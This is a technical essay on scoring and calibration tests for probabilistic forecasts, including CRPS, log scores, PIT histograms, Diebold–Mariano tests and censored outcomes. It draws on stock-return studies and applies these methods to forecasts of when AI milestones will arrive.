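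CRPS also stays finite when a forecast gave the outcome zero probability, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out, and some analysts value this. If the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a 10% fall in a share index adds as much to the total CRPS as 17 ordinary days, and as much to the total log score as 36. Other analysts find CRPS too generous, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes it as at times "quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions".

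Du's strongest objection concerns forecasts with two peaks. A forecaster might put half their probability on the first day of 2027 and half on the first day of 2031, perhaps because everything depends on which of two projects succeeds. Their CRPS is 1 year if the milestone arrives on either day, or on any day in between, even though they gave the days in between no probability. If each peak has a little width, a date in the middle of the gap scores slightly better than the centre of either peak, because CRPS is always lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, however little probability lies there. Crisóstomo and Couso repeat the common claim that CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome, which is true of many forecasts, including the one for 2028 that opened this discussion of near misses, but not of all.

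If one of the forecasts is the true distribution, it will have the best average on both the log score and CRPS, given enough outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and four forecasters, one of whom knew the true distribution, and both scores ranked all four in the same order. With real forecasts, the order can differ even over a long record. Among Crisóstomo and Couso's 15 methods, the same one came first on the log score and on their return-based CRPS. But a method that takes the distribution directly from option prices came third on the log score and seventh on CRPS, and a model with random volatility and sudden jumps came sixth on the log score and second on CRPS. The two scores also lead to different conclusions on some of Metaculus's AI questions, as its track record will show.

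Which score to use depends on the harm a bad forecast would do. CRPS suits a planner whose losses grow with the number of years the forecast is off, such as a company deciding when to build a data centre. In the 2028 example, a plan built around the first forecast would have been ready a year early, which might be tolerable. The log score suits anyone who could be badly hurt by treating a real possibility as negligible. An insurer who relied on the first forecast would have sold cover against arrival in 2028 or later for almost nothing, and had to pay out on all of it. The log score also suits a government that would drop its safety preparations because a forecaster had all but ruled out an early date.

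Du recommends always including the log score in an evaluation. That seems sensible for AI milestones when forecasters have given full distributions, with CRPS reported alongside it to show how far off they were in years. But many AI predictions give only a single year. If the analyst treats such a prediction as an exact date, its log loss is infinite unless the date is exactly right, so only CRPS is useful for comparing it with other forecasts.

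## Calibration tests based on the probability integral transform

Ana beat Ben on both scores, but her lower loss doesn't show that her probabilities are calibrated. Analysts of return forecasts check calibration with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is F evaluated at the outcome. For a milestone, the PIT value is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by the date the milestone actually arrived, which was 0.53 for Ana and 0.22 for Ben. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any unevenness can suggest how the forecasts are miscalibrated.

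### Why the values are uniform

Suppose the outcome Y really has the continuous distribution F that the forecaster reported, and let U = F(Y). For any u between 0 and 1, U is at most u exactly when Y is at or below the forecast's u-quantile, F⁻¹(u). Therefore

P(U ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

which is the uniform distribution. The shape of F drops out, so PIT values for a milestone one year away and for another 20 years away can go into the same histogram.

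If the true distribution is G instead, the same steps give P(U ≤ u) = G(F⁻¹(u)), and the density of U is the ratio of the true density to the forecast density at F⁻¹(u). If Ana's distribution is the true one for many such milestones, Ben's PIT values have density 3(1 − u)², and 87.5% of them are below 0.5. If Ben's is the true one, 46% of Ana's PIT values are above 0.9.

The proof applies only to forecasts whose cumulative distribution has no jumps. For other forecasts, Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, define the PIT value as a random draw from the range of the jump. If a forecaster gives 30% to dates before an annual contest and 20% to the day of the contest, and the milestone arrives that day, the forecast's PIT value is a random number between 0.30 and 0.50.

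Return forecasters issue a new density every day. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, the published version of their 1997 paper, prove that correct one-step-ahead forecasts have PIT values that are independent as well as uniform. A correct forecast is the true distribution given everything that has happened so far, so today's PIT value is uniform whatever the earlier ones were, and a run of low values doesn't make another low one more likely. They prove this by writing the joint density of the returns as a product of one-day densities and changing variables from returns to PIT values. Each day then contributes a factor to the joint density of the PIT values, equal to the true density divided by the forecast density, which is always 1 if the forecasts are correct.

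The argument requires each outcome to be known before the forecaster makes the next forecast. When forecasts are made two days ahead, a shock on Tuesday can affect both Tuesday's and Wednesday's outcomes after the forecaster has committed to densities for both. Neighbouring PIT values are then dependent even if every forecast is correct. Diebold and colleagues suggest testing odd and even days separately, each at half the usual significance level, and rejecting the forecasts if either half fails.

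### Reading a histogram

If a forecast is too wide, outcomes rarely reach its outer quantiles, so the PIT values cluster in the middle of the histogram. If it is too narrow, too many outcomes fall beyond those quantiles and the histogram is U-shaped. A biased forecast produces a sloped histogram. For milestones, a histogram that is high on the left means they arrived earlier than forecast. The table gives the expected share of PIT values in each fifth of the range when outcomes follow a standard normal distribution.

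| Forecast | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Twice the right width | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |
| Half the right width | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| One standard deviation too late | 56% | 21% | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| One too late half the time, one too early otherwise | 30% | 14% | 12% | 14% | 30% |

The last row looks much like the row for narrow forecasts, although these forecasts have exactly the right width. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill warned of this in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), about the equivalent histogram for sets of simulated weather forecasts. A forecaster who always predicts software milestones too late and robotics milestones too early would produce the same U shape. Widening every forecast would flatten the histogram somewhat without correcting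 either bias.

Chance also makes histograms uneven. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, draw a band around the expected height of each bar. With five bars and 100 independent outcomes, each bar should hold between 12% and 28% of the values 95% of the time. For small samples, a plot of the share of PIT values at or below each level is often better than a histogram, because it doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

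### Seventeen years of daily stock returns

Diebold and colleagues applied these ideas to daily returns on the S&P 500, including dividends, from July 1962 through 1995. They fitted their models to the 4,133 trading days through 1978 and then kept the settings fixed. They used each model to produce a density forecast for each of the 4,298 trading days from 1979 through 1995.

The simplest forecast was the same standard bell curve every day. The histogram of its probability integral transform values had a butterfly shape, with a hump in the middle and a wing at each end, because there were more quiet days and more extreme days than expected under that curve, and fewer in between.

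They also looked for dependence by computing the autocorrelations of the PIT values' deviations from their mean, and of the squares, cubes and fourth powers of those deviations. The squared deviation is large when a return lands in either tail of its forecast. For the fixed bell curve, the squares and fourth powers were strongly autocorrelated, so days in the tails tended to follow one another, because the forecast did not account for volatility clustering.

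The second model kept the bell curve but let its width follow a GARCH model and its centre depend on the previous day's surprise. It had scored best on the earlier data under two standard model-selection criteria. The autocorrelations no longer showed evidence of neglected volatility, and the histogram was much flatter, though it still had a slight butterfly shape. Replacing the bell curve with a fatter-tailed Student t distribution improved the histogram a little more, and the autocorrelations stayed good. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling volatility.

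Diebold and colleagues made these judgements by eye, with the help of 95% bands. They prefer graphs because a single test of uniformity and independence doesn't show which of the two failed, or how. Even a graph doesn't always identify the fault. In the 1997 draft, they caution that a forecaster who models volatility perfectly but assumes the wrong shape for the density can still have dependent PIT values.

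Their simulated returns, drawn from a known model, show why both checks matter. One forecast repeated the long-run distribution of returns every day. Its histogram was almost perfect, but the autocorrelations showed that it had missed all the changes in volatility.

### What three common tests detect

In an invented example, ten forecasts of independent outcomes have PIT values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.35, 0.60, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.996. Six outcomes fall outside the central 80% of their forecasts, where a calibrated forecaster would expect two, so the forecasts look too narrow.

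The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between u and the share of PIT values at or below u. Here the largest gap is at u = 0.12, where it is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28 because four of the ten values are at or below 0.12. A calibrated forecaster with ten outcomes would have a gap of at least 0.28 about 35% of the time and a gap of more than 0.41 only 5% of the time, so the test doesn't reject these forecasts at the 5% level. The test is best at detecting bias, because a surplus of low values keeps widening the gap as u rises. When forecasts are too narrow, the shortage of values in the middle offsets the surplus at the low end before the gap gets very large.

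The Anderson–Darling test uses the gaps at every level and gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. With n values, the statistic is

n ∫ (share at or below u − u)² / (u(1 − u)) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. It is 2.79 for the ten values, and the 5% threshold is 2.49, so this test does reject. Rossi and Sekhposyan cite two simulation studies in which it detected miscalibration more often than Kolmogorov–Smirnov did.

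The Berkowitz test, published by Jeremy Berkowitz in 2001, has four steps.

1. Convert each PIT value to the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.02 becomes −2.05. If the PIT values are uniform and independent, the converted values are independent draws from that bell curve.
2. Fit a model in which each converted value depends on the one before it. The model has a mean μ, an autocorrelation ρ and a standard deviation σ for the part that the previous value doesn't explain.
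3. Compute the log-likelihood of the fitted model and that of the same model with μ = 0, ρ = 0 and σ = 1.
4. Double the difference and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 7.8.

The test can detect bias, the wrong forecast width and dependence between neighbouring outcomes. The ten values are sorted by size, so their autocorrelation is meaningless, but analysts can test the mean and variance alone. The converted values have a mean of about 0 and a variance of 3.1 instead of 1. The statistic is 9.6, above the threshold of about 6, so the test rejects the forecasts as too narrow.

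Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, an early version of the paper, reports good power with samples as small as 100. The test has this power because it targets a few specific faults, so it can miss others. It doesn't check whether the converted values are normally distributed, so the software package documented by Ghalanos in *BerkowitzTest* reports a separate test for normality. *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* describes three situations common in risk management in which tests of this kind fail to detect wrong densities, but still recommends using them with other diagnostics.

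Folding the PIT values makes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test much better at detecting forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, replaces each PIT value u with |2u − 1|, the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. Folded values are also uniform for a calibrated forecaster, and overly narrow forecasts push them toward 1. For the ten values, folding raises the largest gap from 0.28 to 0.56, and the test easily rejects calibration. But folding hides bias, because 0.02 and 0.98 both become 0.96. Valentin also gives one-sided versions, which reject overconfident forecasts and accept cautious ones.

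An analyst should choose which tests to run before seeing the PIT values, because six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of rejecting a perfectly calibrated forecaster at least once.

### Using old PIT values to correct new forecasts

If 40% of past outcomes fell below a forecaster's 20% quantiles, it makes sense to treat the next 20% quantile as a 40% quantile. This adjustment, called recalibration, replaces the forecast F(y) with τ(F(y)), where τ is an increasing map from [0, 1] onto itself. The best map is the cumulative distribution function of the forecaster's PIT values.

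For example, if Ana's distribution is correct, Ben's PIT values have the cumulative distribution function 1 − (1 − u)³. Applying that function to Ben's forecast gives 1 − (e^(−t/12))³ = 1 − e^(−t/4), which is Ana's forecast. His expected log loss falls by 0.43, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, show that this is the most that recalibration can achieve in general. The expected gain in log score can't exceed the divergence of the PIT values' distribution from the uniform one, so a nearly calibrated forecaster has little to gain.

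In practice the map has to come from a limited number of past PIT values. Wu and Griffin compare a simple family of maps with two parameters and a flexible spline with 13 or more. For each family, they try one version that weights all past PIT values equally and two that adapt as new ones arrive. One of the adaptive versions also uses a small neural network to adjust the map to the shape of the current forecast. They check the results with the three tests above and three others: a chi-squared test on histogram bars, a test of skewness and kurtosis, and the Ljung–Box test for autocorrelation at several lags. (Their log score is a reward, so the signs are reversed here.)

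They first recalibrated forecasts of monthly returns on nine currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2020. These forecasts combined the densities from 32 models and were already close to calibrated. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the nine, and six currencies passed at least five of the six tests. The yen passed only two, and every recalibration method raised that to five. But no method significantly improved the log score for any currency, and the static spline worsened it by about 0.04 a month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. A second way of combining the same models gave intervals that were too wide, with the 90% intervals containing up to 96% of outcomes. For these forecasts, the simple adaptive maps significantly improved the log score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, by up to 0.05 a month.

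For quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, the combined forecast from four models tended to be too high. It failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling, chi-squared and Berkowitz tests under all 12 settings that Wu and Griffin tried. After recalibration by any of six methods, it passed all four tests, although the Ljung–Box test still detected autocorrelation. Recalibration did much less for accuracy. The best method lowered the average log loss by 0.032 a quarter, which was not statistically significant, and the static spline raised it by 0.045. The clearest benefit was to interval forecasts. One adaptive method improved the 95% interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, by about 9%.

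Wu and Griffin suspect that the static spline did badly on inflation because it had to estimate 13 parameters from at most 150 PIT values. A forecaster of AI milestones might have five or ten values. Even a two-parameter map would mostly fit noise, though a large and consistent bias might still justify a rough correction.

### Forecasters who pass without knowing much

The theorem runs in one direction only: correct forecasts have uniform PIT values, but uniform PIT values don't imply correct forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show how far wrong a forecaster can be and still pass. In their simulation, the one on which the log score and CRPS agreed, each outcome comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a signal that changes every time. The signal itself comes from a standard bell curve. There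 are four forecasters:

- The ideal forecaster sees the signal and reports the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores the signal and always reports the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has a variance of 2.
- The unfocused forecaster reports an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted by 1, with a coin toss deciding the direction of the shift.
- Hamill's forecaster, adapted from his 2001 paper, picks at random among three wrong forecasts. One is centred 0.5 too high, one is centred 0.5 too low, and one has the right centre but is 30% too wide.

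All four histograms are essentially flat, and between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes fall in each forecaster's 90% intervals. But the last two forecasters never report the true distribution; their errors cancel in the histogram. The unfocused forecaster's upward shifts produce too many low PIT values and its downward shifts produce too many high ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. For Hamill's forecaster, the two biased forecasts together produce a U shape, and the wide forecast produces a hump that fills it in. This cancellation isn't exact, but the remaining gap, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is at most 0.0032. For long series, the test's 5% threshold is about 1.36/√n, so it would take around 180,000 outcomes for the threshold to fall that low.

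Checking for independence doesn't help either. Each forecaster's PIT values are independent of one another because the signals are. In Diebold and colleagues' simulation, one forecast repeated the long-run distribution. The autocorrelations revealed this only because volatility on one day was related to volatility on the next.

Measures of sharpness and proper scores do separate the four.

| Forecaster | Average width of 50% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
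|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.35 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 1.49 | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 1.52 | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 1.91 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Proper scores take account of both qualities. Gneiting and Resin describe how to split an average score into three parts, for features of a forecast such as its mean or the probability of passing a threshold:

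average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts distinguish cases with different outcomes, and uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. The climatological forecaster has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score equals the uncertainty.

The climatological forecaster still differs in an important way from the two who are always wrong. Gneiting and Resin use a stricter standard, auto-calibration, under which the outcomes that follow any particular forecast must have the distribution that was forecast. The climatological forecaster meets this standard, since the long-run distribution is correct for someone who knows nothing about the signal. The unfocused forecaster does not meet it, which an evaluator could show by separating the forecasts shifted upward from those shifted downward, given enough outcomes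 in each group.

### PIT values for milestone dates

A calibrated forecaster is as likely to get a PIT value between 0.2 and 0.3 as one between 0.5 and 0.6, so Ana's 0.53 is no better than Ben's 0.22. Someone whose values were always close to 0.5 would be giving distributions that were far too wide. One outcome can't show whether either of them is calibrated, and even with ten, chance can strongly affect the results. In Valentin's simulations with samples of that size, a perfectly calibrated model sometimes looks overconfident and sometimes too cautious.

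Some of the theory carries over directly to milestones. The proof that F(Y) is uniform applies to a single forecast of a single date, and doesn't require an ordered series of forecasts. The forecast can come from a statistical model or from someone's judgement. Diebold and colleagues point out that their methods apply equally to surveys in which economists give probabilities for inflation.

Only the independence result requires an ordered series. Suppose someone forecasts ten AI milestones on the same day in 2025. If progress is then unusually fast, most of the ten will arrive early and have low PIT values, even if the forecaster gave fast progress the right probability. Each value is uniform on its own, but together they can produce a steeply sloping histogram. The bands on histograms and the usual thresholds for all three tests assume independence, so using them here would mean rejecting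 calibrated forecasters too often.

For forecasts two days ahead, the remedy was to test odd and even days separately. Doing the same for annual forecasts of milestones that might be ten years away would leave one forecast per decade in each group. Return forecasters can divide their data this way because they have thousands of outcomes.

Revised forecasts of the same milestone have related PIT values too. Suppose Ana repeats her forecast after one year and again after two, each time with a mean remaining wait of 4 years. If the milestone arrives 3 years after her first forecast, the three forecasts have PIT values of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.22, and the second and third values can be calculated from the first.

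Autocorrelations also depend on the order of the observations. Trading days have a natural order, but an analyst could sort milestones by forecast date or arrival date and get different autocorrelations. It therefore seems best to drop the autocorrelation part of the Berkowitz test for milestones and keep the mean and variance parts, with thresholds that allow for related outcomes. Even then, milestones that haven't arrived have no PIT values, so the values available on any evaluation date come disproportionately from milestones that arrived early.

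## Testing whether one forecaster scores better than another

Ana's log loss was 0.60 lower than Ben's on the only milestone they both forecast. Even two equally good forecasters will nearly always get different scores, so a lower average loss may just be luck. Forecasters of returns usually check for this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It compares the average gap between two forecasters' scores with the gaps that chance could produce.

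### The Diebold–Mariano test

For each outcome, take Ben's loss minus Ana's, so that a positive difference favours Ana. The test then has three steps.

1. Average the differences over the n outcomes to get d̄.
2. Estimate the standard error of d̄. If the differences are independent and have standard deviation s, it is s/√n. If neighbouring differences are related, it is √((s² + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/n), where γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart.
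3. Divide d̄ by its standard error and compare the ratio with a standard bell curve. A ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 rejects equal expected losses at the 5% level.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, calls the test "almost embarrassingly" simple. It assumes only that the differences between the two forecasters' losses have a constant mean and variance over time, and that the covariance between any two differences depends only on how far apart they are in time. The losses themselves can drift, as long as the drift is the same for both forecasters and cancels in the difference. The forecasts can come from a model, a survey, a prediction market or an expert's judgement, so in principle the test can compare AI forecasters too.

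Amisano and Giacomini (2005), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, extended the approach to density forecasts by testing differences in log scores. Differences in CRPS can be tested the same way.

### Overlapping horizons

Suppose an analyst forecasts the return over the next 21 trading days and issues a new forecast every day. Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share 20 of their 21 days. If daily returns are independent, the two 21-day returns have a correlation of 20/21, or 0.95, and for forecasts k days apart the correlation is 1 − k/21. If the score differences have the same correlations, the sum inside the standard error is 21s² instead of s². A year of 252 daily forecasts then carries as much information as 12 independent ones. If the analyst used s/√n anyway, the test would find a difference between two equally good forecasters about 67% of the time instead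 of 5%.

The correction in step 2 needs plenty of data. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples*, found that when forecasts look several periods ahead and the sample is small, the estimated sum is often negative, so the standard error can't be computed. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, offer a version of the test that keeps the right rate of false rejections with few observations.

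The simplest remedy is to use only forecasts that don't overlap, but this leaves few outcomes at long horizons. Shackleton and two co-authors (2010) did this for the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2004 and had 3,520 one-day outcomes but only 58 twelve-week ones.

### Option prices against past returns

An option's price depends on how likely the index is to end up above or below a certain level, so the prices of many options together imply a density for the index. This density also reflects what investors will pay for protection, which tends to make large losses look more likely than they are. Forecasters can instead build a density from past returns.

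Crisóstomo and Couso compared five option-based methods with ten historical ones for forecasting Spain's IBEX 35. The historical methods were five models, each fitted once to the past six months and once to the past five years. Each forecast covered the 28 days up to the options' monthly expiry date, so none of the 254 forecasts overlapped. They checked calibration with the Berkowitz and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and a test of skewness and kurtosis. The table lists the seven methods with the best log scores and their leads over the simplest historical method, totalled over all 254 months.

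| Method | Source | Lead in log score | Rank on CRPS | Calibration tests failed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance Gamma (many small moves, rare large jumps) | options | 31.3 | 1 | none |
| Asymmetric GARCH with resampled shocks | past 5 years | 28.7 | 5 | none |
| Density taken directly from option prices | options | 27.7 | 7 | Berkowitz, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
| Heston (random volatility) | options | 26.8 | 6 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, skewness and kurtosis |
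| GARCH with a bell curve | past 5 years | 26.3 | 3 | none |
| Bates (random volatility and jumps) | options | 24.0 | 2 | none |
| Log-normal | options | 21.5 | 4 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |

Variance Gamma ranked first on both scores and passed all three calibration tests. The top seven are also the same on both scores, and each of the other eight methods failed at least one calibration test. But the methods ranked third and fourth on the log score each failed two tests. Crisóstomo and Couso attribute the Heston model's good log score to its very fat tails, which help in months with extreme returns but worsen its CRPS.

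The paper concludes that option-based densities are more informative than historical ones, but it doesn't test whether any of the differences could be due to chance. The average lead was 26 for the option-based methods and 19 for the historical methods with five years of data. The best option-based method beat the best historical one by 2.5 over the whole period, or 0.010 a month. That would be significant at the 5% level only if the monthly differences had a standard deviation below about 0.08.

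Shackleton and colleagues did test their score differences. Their best method for one-day forecasts, a recalibrated model of five-minute returns, scored significantly better than only five of the nine other methods. Against the remaining four, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.94. Two of those four were option-based, and their daily score differences from the best method had implied standard deviations of about 0.24 and 0.32. If the monthly differences in the Spanish study varied that much, the lead of 2.5 could easily be due to chance.

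Shackleton and colleagues also calculated a 99.2% probability that their winning method was the correct one. That calculation assumes that one of the ten methods is exactly right, whereas the Diebold–Mariano test allows for all of them being wrong. The test's more cautious result seems the better guide for financial models and for AI forecasts.

### Many forecasters at once

The more forecasters are compared, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck. Bao and colleagues compared 79 models with their benchmark. If every model had been exactly as good as the benchmark, separate one-sided tests at the 5% level would have picked out about four as better. They therefore used a "reality check", which resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest lead would be if no model were truly better.

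If no model were better than the benchmark, the chance of a lead as large as the one observed would be 0.7% for the S&P 500 and 14.5% for the NASDAQ, or 9.7% for the NASDAQ with a less conservative version of the check. The NASDAQ result was not convincing evidence, even though at least one model beat the benchmark by 0.022 a day over 1,700 days.

*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduced a method of the same name that compares forecasters without a benchmark. The analyst tests whether all the forecasters are equally good. If the test rejects this, the analyst removes the forecaster with the worst record and tests the rest, repeating until the test no longer rejects. Given enough data, the remaining set contains the best forecaster with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

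When the data are uninformative, few forecasters drop out of the set, which Hansen and colleagues regard as a strength. In their comparison of US inflation forecasts, only a few models stayed in the set when inflation was volatile, but a calmer period gave much less information about which models were best. With a handful of AI milestones, the set would probably include nearly every forecaster.

### How many outcomes a test needs

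Suppose the true mean difference is d, the standard deviation is s and the n outcomes are independent. The ratio in step 3 then roughly follows a bell curve with mean d√n/s and standard deviation 1. To have an 80% chance of exceeding 1.96, its mean must be 0.84 higher than that, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So d√n/s must be 2.80, which gives

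n ≈ (2.8 s/d)².

Halving the score difference between two forecasters quadruples the number of independent outcomes needed to detect it. A difference of half a standard deviation takes about 31 outcomes to detect, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 196.

Comparing forecasts of returns can require far more data than that. In Shackleton and colleagues' study, the winning model beat the same model without recalibration by 4.9 over 3,520 days, with a ratio of 0.74. If that lead reflects the true difference, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 50,000 trading days, or 200 years.

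Ana and Ben disagree much more than that. On the log score, Ben's loss minus Ana's is ln 3 − y/6 if the milestone arrives after y years. If Ana's distribution is right, this difference has a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so about 19 independent milestones of the same kind would be enough. If Ben's is right, it would take 39. The corresponding figures for CRPS are 13 and 48, so which score requires fewer outcomes depends on whose distribution is right.

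These numbers are fairly small only because Ben's mean wait is three times Ana's. If Ben's mean were 5 years instead of 12, and Ana were right, it would take almost 600 milestones to tell them apart using the log score.

### The same questions on the same date

Every difference in the test has to come from two forecasts of the same outcome, which removes some of the luck that the forecasters share. If Ana's distribution is right, the standard deviation across milestones is 1 for her log loss and 0.33 for Ben's. Both losses are higher when a milestone arrives late, so part of the variation cancels, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.67. If they had forecast separate sets of milestones, the difference would have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.33²), or 1.05, and they would need 47 milestones each instead of 19 in common.

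Both forecasts must also be made on the same day. Suppose Ana repeats her forecast two years later, still with a mean remaining wait of 4 years, and the milestone arrives a year after that. Her later forecast has a log loss of 1.64, compared with 2.14 for the original. The improvement of 0.50 is almost as large as her lead over Ben, but it comes only from knowing that the milestone hadn't arrived in those two years.

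An analyst can avoid this by picking a date and using the latest forecast each person had made by then. Someone who last updated a year earlier will still be at a disadvantage, so the analyst should decide in advance whether to score the old forecast or leave that person out.

### What goes wrong with milestones

Return forecasters usually compare forecasts with the same horizon, but AI milestones may be one year away or twenty. When time is measured in years, CRPS differences are typically larger for distant milestones, so their variance isn't constant. Log-score differences depend less on the horizon. For example, if Ben's mean wait is always three times Ana's and hers is always right, the log-score difference has the same mean and standard deviation at every horizon. But forecasters may well agree about next year and disagree about the 2040s, and in that case the mean difference changes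 with the horizon under either score.

Relative skill can also change over time. In the Spanish study, with both models fitted to five years of returns, GARCH with a fat-tailed Student t distribution was 0.6 ahead of the bell-curve version from 1995 to 2006 and 7.5 behind it from 2007 to 2016. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that such changes inflate the estimated standard error. In long samples, the usual test then almost never finds a difference between forecasters who are equally good on average, but it is also worse at detecting real differences. They propose measuring variation around a local average instead of the overall one.

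Adjusting the standard error for correlation over time requires a long, ordered series, which milestones don't provide. Ana may score better than Ben when AI progress is fast and worse when it is slow. If all the resolved milestones come from one fast period, we can't tell how the two would compare in a slow one, however we adjust the standard error. Milestones that arrive together for a common reason also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

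The bell curve is a poor approximation with only five outcomes. The analyst has to estimate s from the same five differences, so even if these follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.96 gives a false positive 12% of the time when the forecasters are equally good. Using Student's t distribution raises the threshold to 2.78 and corrects this. This correction assumes a bell curve, but score differences can be very lopsided. For one milestone, Ana can beat Ben by at most 1.10 on the log score, while he can beat her by any amount if the milestone is late enough.

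Five outcomes also give the test little power. By the formula, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.25 standard deviations, about twice Ana's expected lead if her distribution is right. After five independent milestones, Ben would still have the better average log score 9% of the time if Ana's distribution were right, and Ana would have the better score 14% of the time if Ben's were right.

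More outcomes wouldn't help an analyst who scored only the milestones that had already arrived. *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) describes the same problem with returns. If an analyst computes log scores only for large losses, a fat-tailed forecast beats a bell curve even when the bell curve is the true distribution, because the fat-tailed forecast has more density at every large loss. Similarly, Ana's forecast has more density than Ben's at every date in the first 6.6 years. If the analyst scored only the milestones that arrived within six years, she would beat him on every one, even if his distribution were exactly right.

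## Scoring milestones that have not yet been reached

On any evaluation date, some milestones will not have been reached, and their dates are known only to be later than the evaluation date. Statisticians call such outcomes right-censored, a term from survival studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. Leaving these milestones out and scoring only the rest can make a perfect forecaster look worse than one who predicts dates far too early.

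Suppose that 20 milestones each have an exponential waiting time with a true mean of 10 years, and an evaluator scores the forecasts after 3 years. Each milestone has a 26% chance of arriving by then, so about five arrive. A forecaster who gave exactly the right distribution for all 20 will have PIT values below 0.26 on all five, because the forecast CDF only reaches 0.26 at 3 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will always reject these five values, since five independent uniform values would differ this much from the uniform distribution less than 0.3% of the time. The forecasts also look far too late, because the five milestones took 1.4 years on average and the forecast median was 6.9 years.

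A hasty forecaster who gave every milestone a mean wait of 2 years looks much better. Their PIT values on the reached milestones average 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected of a calibrated forecaster. They also win easily on both scores, unless the scores account for the unreached milestones. The table gives expected losses per milestone.

| | Correct forecaster (mean 10 years) | Hasty forecaster (mean 2 years) |
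|---|---|---|
| Log score, reached milestones only | 2.45 | 1.41 |
| CRPS, reached milestones only | 3.83 | 0.57 |
| Censored log score, all milestones | 0.86 | 1.48 |
| Fixed-date CRPS, all milestones | 0.34 | 0.76 |

The last two rows use scores designed for right-censored outcomes, and they put the correct forecaster first.

Using the outcome to decide which forecasts to score distorts the evaluation. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that evaluators who look only at extreme events will discredit even the most skilful forecasts when the events are hard to predict. Selecting forecasts by what they predicted avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator could score only the milestones that forecasters had thought likely to arrive within 3 years, as long as those that did not arrive stay in the sample.

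### Repairing the PIT values

One remedy is to divide each reached milestone's PIT value by F at the evaluation date. If the evaluation date is c years after the forecast and the milestone arrived after y years, the adjusted value is F(y)/F(c). For a correct forecast and any u between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ u·F(c), given Y ≤ c) = u·F(c)/F(c) = u,

so the adjusted values are uniform. In the example, a milestone that arrived after 1.5 years has a PIT value of 0.14 and an adjusted value of 0.54. Each forecast has its own F(c), so the method also works for milestones with different forecasts or different forecast dates.

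The adjusted values test only whether the arrivals came at the right times within the three years, not whether there were as many as forecast. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that PIT values computed within a region do not reflect how often outcomes land there. A forecaster who halved the correct probability of arrival at every date up to three years would have the same adjusted values as one who gave the correct probabilities.

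The evaluator therefore also has to compare the number of milestones reached with the number expected, which is the sum of F(c) over all forecasts. The correct forecaster expects 5.2 of the 20 milestones to be reached, and if the milestones are independent, the actual number will be between 2 and 9 about 96% of the time. The hasty forecaster expects 15.5. The forecaster who halved the probabilities expects 2.6, so a count of five would not be enough to reveal that error.

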